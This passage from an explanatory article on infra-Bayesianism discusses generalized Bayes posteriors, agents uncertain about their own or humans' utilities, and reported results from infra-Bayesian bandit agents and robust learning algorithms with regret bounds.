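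Bissiri and colleagues argue that this is a valid way to update beliefs. They treat reporting a belief as an action and choose the report that minimizes the expected loss plus a penalty for departing from the prior. They also require that updating on two observations in turn gives the same result as updating on both at once, which determines the form of the penalty.

McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, dispute that the result is always a belief. They call it a belief posterior if it could come from applying Bayes' rule to a probability model of the data. Otherwise it is a decision posterior, a set of weights for choosing at random among actions or candidate values. In that case, the "prior" is only a default rule. Their criterion is that a loss-based posterior is a belief posterior if and only if some family of likelihoods p satisfies

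l(θ, x) = −(1/η) × log p(x | θ) + d(x)

Here d(x) depends only on the data, so it cancels when the weights are normalized. The learning rate η multiplies the loss in the update. In Bayes' rule the probability model fixes η, but with other losses the analyst has to choose it. With η = 0.1, the weights in the median example would be about 0.45 and 0.55.

One of their examples, which estimates how widely data spread around zero using the loss x²/(2σ²) for a spread of σ, fails the test. Any observation other than 0 has a smaller loss under a larger σ, so it shifts weight toward larger values of σ. No likelihood could do this, because a larger σ would have to make every nonzero observation more probable, while the probabilities must sum to 1 for every σ. The usual bell-curve model avoids this by adding log σ to the loss, which penalizes large values of σ.

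The loss for the median passes the test because the Laplace distribution has the required likelihood. But someone may use this loss without believing that the data follow that distribution, so passing the test shows only that the weights could be somebody's beliefs.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to infra-Bayesianism, because the loss replaces a likelihood, whereas g assigns values to excluded outcomes. Each distribution in an infra-Bayesian agent's set still gives the evidence an ordinary probability. But the reasoning about σ carries over to the weights of rival hypotheses. When the ambiguous urn gained weight after either answer, its factors were 5/6 for "not yellow" and 1/2 for "yellow", which can't be likelihoods because they add up to more than 1.

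McAlinn and Takanashi also warn against treating the normalizing constant of a decision posterior as evidence for a model. Adding a term d(x) to the loss changes the constant but not the posterior, so two analysts could agree on every weight and still report different evidence.

Infra-Bayesian weights have a related problem, because rescaling every utility can change them even though the agent's preferences stay the same. Suppose that in the two-urn example, a winning bet and a yellow marble are each worth 1. After "not yellow", the ambiguous urn has a weight of 3/5, but if we halve every utility, the weight becomes 1/2. The agent still bets on the ambiguous urn, because a win there now has an updated value of 0.75, compared with 0.5 for the precise urn. We could fix the scale by always giving the best possible outcome a utility of 1, but then adding a better prize unrelated to the urns could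 change the weight.

McAlinn and Takanashi associate belief posteriors with dynamic consistency, and decision posteriors with getting the same result whether updating happens in steps or all at once. The infra-Bayesian update has both properties if g stays fixed, so its posterior doesn't fit neatly into either category. It seems best to call the posterior's measures beliefs and its constants part of a plan. The weights of rival hypotheses combine the two, which fits Kosoy and Appel's description of the factor as a "caring-measure".

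### An agent unsure of its own utility

The update requires a value for every excluded outcome, but an agent may not know those values. The natural fix is to include the unknown values in the outcomes. In the urn example, one outcome could be "the marble is yellow, and yellow pays 1", and another "the marble is yellow, and yellow pays 0". The agent knows the utility of each, so it can use the ordinary update.

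If the agent thinks yellow pays 1 with probability p, regardless of what the urn contains, and won't learn the payoff before betting, it acts as if yellow paid p. If it has Knightian uncertainty about the payoff, Murphy sets it to 0 and the agent bets on red.

One drawback of this repair is that the number of candidate utility functions grows quickly. Ten outcomes with two possible values each give 1,024 candidates. The agent also has to put the candidates on a common scale, because doubling all the utilities in one gives that candidate more influence. A Bayesian also needs a common scale when choosing, but not when updating.

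A less obvious problem arises if the agent later learns its own values. Suppose yellow is equally likely to pay 0 or 1, and if the marble is not yellow, the agent learns what yellow pays before it bets.

| Bet if yellow would have paid 0 | Bet if yellow would have paid 1 | Guaranteed expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| red | blue | 1/2 |
| blue | red | 1/2 |
| red | red | 1/3 |
| blue | blue | 1/3 |

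The first plan is what Ana and Ben would do. The second is just as good, because more blue marbles help the bet on blue exactly as much as they hurt the other branch, where red and yellow pay. Suppose the agent learns that yellow would have paid 1. It should bet on blue if it would have bet on red had it learned otherwise, and on red if it would have bet on blue. Although it now knows its whole utility function, it can't just update as Ben does, because it also has to consider what it would have done and received if its values had been different.

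Even an agent that keeps its prior and its record must break the tie the same way every time if it recomputes the best plan after each observation. Otherwise it may follow one plan in one branch and the other plan in the other, which guarantees only 1/3.

### Learning someone else's values

Uncertainty about utility is central to value learning, in which an AI system has to work out what people want and act on it. A LessWrong reader new to infra-Bayesianism asked whether the theory could handle this uncertainty by treating the unknown human utility function as part of the environment. Murphy would then choose the worst values still consistent with the evidence. The reader wondered whether such an agent would study human values to limit Murphy's options, or see no point in it because Murphy would make the world as bad as possible anyway.

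Finding out what a bet pays before making it can raise the agent's guarantee or leave it unchanged. In the urn example, if the agent has Knightian uncertainty about whether yellow pays 0 or 1, its guarantee is 1/3 whether or not it finds out before betting, because Murphy chooses 0 in both cases. If the two values are equally likely, finding out raises the guarantee from 1/3 to 1/2.

Learning can also help when the uncertainty is Knightian. Suppose an assistant has to bring someone tea or coffee, and the right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. If the assistant doesn't ask, its guarantee is 0 whichever drink it brings, but asking first raises the guarantee to 1. This requires hypotheses that connect the person's answer to what the person wants. If Murphy can choose the answer and the preference separately, asking doesn't raise the guarantee.

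Someone who replied to the reader raised a different obstacle. The utility function that makes a worst-case agent behave well may look strange to people, which is a problem for any method that relies on people to check what the system has learned. The reader answered that a system with the same preferences as humans, including preferences between gambles, must have essentially the same utility function. The first person responded that the utility function behind a given policy depends on how the agent makes decisions.

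The urn example supports the reply. Suppose a person gets nothing for a yellow marble but bets on blue because they think the urn probably holds many blue marbles. A worst-case agent with the full credal set and the person's true utilities would bet on red. A designer could make the agent bet on blue without changing its beliefs by giving yellow a utility above 1/2, even though the person gets nothing for yellow.

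## What have implementations and learning results shown?

In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues presented the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent and tested it on four kinds of small problem. The agent uses the infra-Bayesian update, but none of the tests depends on the utility of the ruled-out outcomes. The learning algorithms that Kosoy and co-authors have published since 2024 don't use the update.

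### A belief that fits in memory

Most of the test problems are bandits. In a bandit problem, the agent pulls one of several slot machine arms each round, and each arm has its own chance of giving a reward. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 or 0. The order of past results doesn't matter, so the software stores only the number of pulls and the number of 1s for each arm.

A single a-measure can contain ordinary probabilities for an arm's chance of giving a reward. If that chance is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7 and the first pull gives a reward, the two possibilities get weights of 0.3 and 0.7. The predicted chance of another reward rises from 0.5 to 0.58, as Bayes' rule requires. A belief represents Knightian uncertainty when it contains several a-measures. The agent then applies the worst-case rule to a list of candidate policies.

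For the off-event utility g, Aryal and colleagues use the agent's own return function, as Kosoy and Appel's consistency theorem requires.

A bandit with only two pulls is small enough to update by hand. The agent's utility is its average reward, and it has Knightian uncertainty about which of two environments it is in:

| Environment | Chance that arm 1 pays | Chance that arm 2 pays |
|---|---|---|
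| A | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The agent pulls arm 1 and gets a reward. If it hadn't, it would have pulled arm 2 next. In A, that branch had probability 0.2 and expected utility 0.1, so it adds 0.02 to A's constant. In B, it had probability 0.6 and expected utility 0.3, so it adds 0.18 to B's constant. Before normalization, the updated belief has a weight of 0.8 and a constant of 0.02 for A, and a weight of 0.4 and a constant of 0.18 for B.

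With one reward already won, pulling arm 1 again has an expected utility of 0.9 in A and 0.7 in B. Pulling arm 2 has an expected utility of 0.6 in A and 0.8 in B.

| Second pull | A | B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| arm 1 | 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.02 = 0.74 | 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.18 = 0.46 | 0.46 |
| arm 2 | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.02 = 0.50 | 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.18 = 0.50 | 0.50 |

The agent switches to arm 2, even though arm 1 has just given a reward. Pulling each arm once guarantees 0.5, and no deterministic plan guarantees more. An agent that conditioned A and B separately would compare 0.7 with 0.6 and stay with arm 1, which would lower its plan's guarantee to 0.46.

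As with the urn, the software needs to store only the two extreme points, A and B, because every mixture of A and B still lies between them after the update.

### Four tests

The first test compared the infra-Bayesian agent with a Bayesian agent on four two-armed bandits. Both agents had the same hypotheses and uniform prior, and the infra-Bayesian agent had only one a-measure. With matched random seeds, their results were identical. This is good evidence that the code works, but g cancels when there is only one a-measure, so an error in g might have gone undetected.

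In the second test, the chance of a reward was between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. An unknown mechanism could set new values before every pull. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4, compared with 0.3 for arm 1. Aryal and colleagues measure performance by regret, the shortfall compared with the best policy for the true environment. The highest possible regret per pull is 0.3 for always pulling arm 2, when the chances are 0.7 and 0.4, and 0.5 for always pulling arm 1, when they are 0.3 and 0.8.

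Each Bayesian agent in this comparison was certain of one extreme combination of chances, and some combinations favor arm 1. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed range would also have pulled arm 2. They also note that the infra-Bayesian agent learns nothing here. It would stay with arm 2 however often arm 1 did better, because the mechanism could change at any time. For the same reason, the agent's credal set is rectangular, so g can't affect which arm it prefers.

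The third test was Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1, and an opaque box holds $10 if a predictor expected the agent to take only the opaque box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right with probability α, always taking only the opaque box earns 10α on average, and always taking both earns 1 + 10(1 − α). Taking one box is better when α is above 0.55. The agent made the best choice at every accuracy tested. But the software gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, and its measures never changed in response to observations. Appel had called this kind of analysis "cheating, in a sense", because it assumes that the agent already has the right hypothesis, and was much more interested in whether an agent can learn such a problem.

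The trap bandit was the only test that combined learning with Knightian uncertainty. One arm paid with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent didn't know which was which. In a safe world that was all. In a risky world, the better-paying arm was also a trap that occasionally gave a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had ordinary probabilities for which arm paid better and Knightian uncertainty about whether the world was risky. The Bayesian agents had a prior for that too, and the ones in this table always chose the arm with the highest expected reward:

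| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 0.000 | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |

These figures fit runs of 100 pulls in which each pull of the trap had a 1% chance of catastrophe and an expected loss of 9.6. If so, the infra-Bayesian agent pulled the trap once in its median run in the mostly risky setting, while the Bayesian with the wrong prior pulled it about 64 times. That Bayesian's catastrophe rate is close to the 0.63 probability that the trap goes off at least once in 100 pulls, so it probably kept pulling the trap until the catastrophe happened. Thompson sampling, a common exploration method, barely helped,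 with a catastrophe rate of 0.645. Even with the correct prior, a Bayesian that used Thompson sampling had a catastrophe rate of 0.075 and a median regret of 28.8, because exploring led it to pull the trap about three times in its median run.

In the mostly safe setting, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to high regret. It learned which arm gave more reward and then avoided it, because that arm would be the trap if the world were risky. Its median regret of 39.6 corresponds to pulling the worse arm 99 times out of 100. The experiment didn't include a Bayesian that wrongly expected mostly risky worlds, but such an agent would presumably have been about as overcautious. Compared with Bayesians that always chose the highest expected reward, the infra-Bayesian agent therefore had lower regret only when the Bayesian's prior greatly underestimated the chance of a risky world.

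The trap bandit doesn't test g either. A risky world is never better than the corresponding safe one, whichever arm the agent pulls and whatever it has seen, so an agent that conditioned the safe and risky families separately should make the same choices. Aryal and colleagues report no comparison between different versions of g, so their results are evidence about the worst-case rule rather than the utility-dependent term. Running their agent with different versions of g on something like the two-pull bandit would test that term directly.

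### Learning without the update

Replying to a suggestion that the framework's guarantees had required a good update rule, Kosoy wrote that such a rule is nice to have, but "in practice it seems more important to have nice learning algorithms". Real agents can't follow the exact rule because they don't have the complete off-history policy that Appel called a "theoretical gold standard".

In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) developed a learning algorithm for bandits in which each arm has a credal set instead of a fixed distribution. In one example, a city sets the timing of its traffic lights every day. The average number of leisure trips is stable, but the split between the beach and the cinema changes unpredictably. A hypothesis can specify the total and leave the split open. The agent doesn't know which hypothesis is true, and each day an adversary may choose any split that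 the true hypothesis allows.

Regret has a different meaning here. It is the total that the best arm would guarantee under the true hypothesis, minus the agent's expected total reward. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Among the hypotheses it hasn't ruled out, it finds the one whose best arm has the highest guaranteed reward.
2. It pulls that arm until the average outcome is informative enough to narrow down the hypotheses substantially.
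3. It discards the hypotheses that fit the average outcome too poorly.

The algorithm is optimistic about which hypothesis is true but assumes the worst case within each one. If the chosen hypothesis is right, the agent gets on average at least the worst-case reward it expected. If rewards keep falling short of that, the agent eventually rules the hypothesis out. Kosoy proved that regret over N rounds grows no faster than √N, apart from logarithmic factors, so the average shortfall per round shrinks toward zero. If the hypotheses are separated by a large enough gap, regret grows only logarithmically.

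The agent doesn't use a-measures or an off-event utility at any step. The reward function helps decide which arm to pull, but the agent discards hypotheses by comparing them with outcomes, not rewards, so the surviving hypotheses record what it has learned without including its reward function.

The result requires hypotheses that state equalities, such as an exact average number of trips. Inequalities, such as "at least this many trips", can be much harder to learn. Kosoy showed that for one family of inequalities, regret can grow almost in proportion to N when the problem has many dimensions.

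*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extended the theory to problems in which each round is an episode of several steps. The agent chooses a complete policy at the start of each episode, so it never has to update partway through. For T episodes, regret again grows no faster than √T, apart from logarithmic factors, whereas the best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). However, the algorithm isn't computationally efficient.

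Their general forecasting method works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a simulated bettor, which makes money if its hypothesis is true and the market's forecasts stray too far from it. Because the algorithm sets the odds to keep the bettors' total wealth constant, no bettor can keep making money indefinitely, which limits how wrong the forecasts can be.

The reward function does influence these forecasts. Suppose an arm's average reward is 0.8, but the market keeps forecasting 0.9. The forecast is consistent with a true hypothesis that the average is at least 0.7, but it is still too optimistic. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a "pessimistic bettor" that gains wealth whenever the reward is lower than the forecast. Unlike the infra-Bayesian update, this learner doesn't keep a constant for the utility of ruled-out branches.

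The newest result, from Kosoy and Pathak's *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026), makes learning fast in the special case where the arms and the outcomes each form a ball and every hypothesis is a set of linear equations. Their learner stores an ellipsoid, a stretched ball that represents which combinations of arm and average outcome it considers possible. When the average outcome falls far enough outside, the learner enlarges the ellipsoid to include it. The learner uses rewards to pick an arm, but the ellipsoid does not include them.

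This learner runs in polynomial time, and its regret also grows no faster than √T, apart from logarithmic factors. The authors first proved a bound of T^(2/3), which OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra improved to √T. Small changes to the assumptions make the problem NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it unless P = NP. One such change is to replace the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the set of all probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes. Avoiding the infra-Bayesian update therefore doesn't make learning easy in general.

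### Why these learners can ignore the other branch

These algorithms can do without the off-event utility partly because the problem setup lets the adversary choose afresh in every round under any one hypothesis, whatever happened before. An agent that knew the true hypothesis could pull the same best arm every time, without considering what would have happened if earlier rounds had gone differently.

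Uncertainty about which hypothesis is true could still make g matter, as it did in the two-pull bandit. But a low-regret learner can fall short of the best plan, as long as the total shortfall becomes small relative to the number of rounds. With a thousand pulls in that bandit, an agent could find out which environment it was in and average close to 0.8 in A or 0.6 in B, whether or not it hedged on the second pull.

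An agent that could compute the exact plan would also learn. Kosoy and Appel proved in 2020 that if a collection of hypotheses is learnable, an agent will learn it by following the best plan for any prior that gives each hypothesis some weight. The infra-Bayesian update is a way to carry out such a plan step by step.

The regret bounds apply to agents that start over in every round or episode. They don't cover an agent with a single long life, where an early choice can permanently rule out later ones. For such an agent, what it stood to gain in another branch may still affect its best choice, however long it has to learn.
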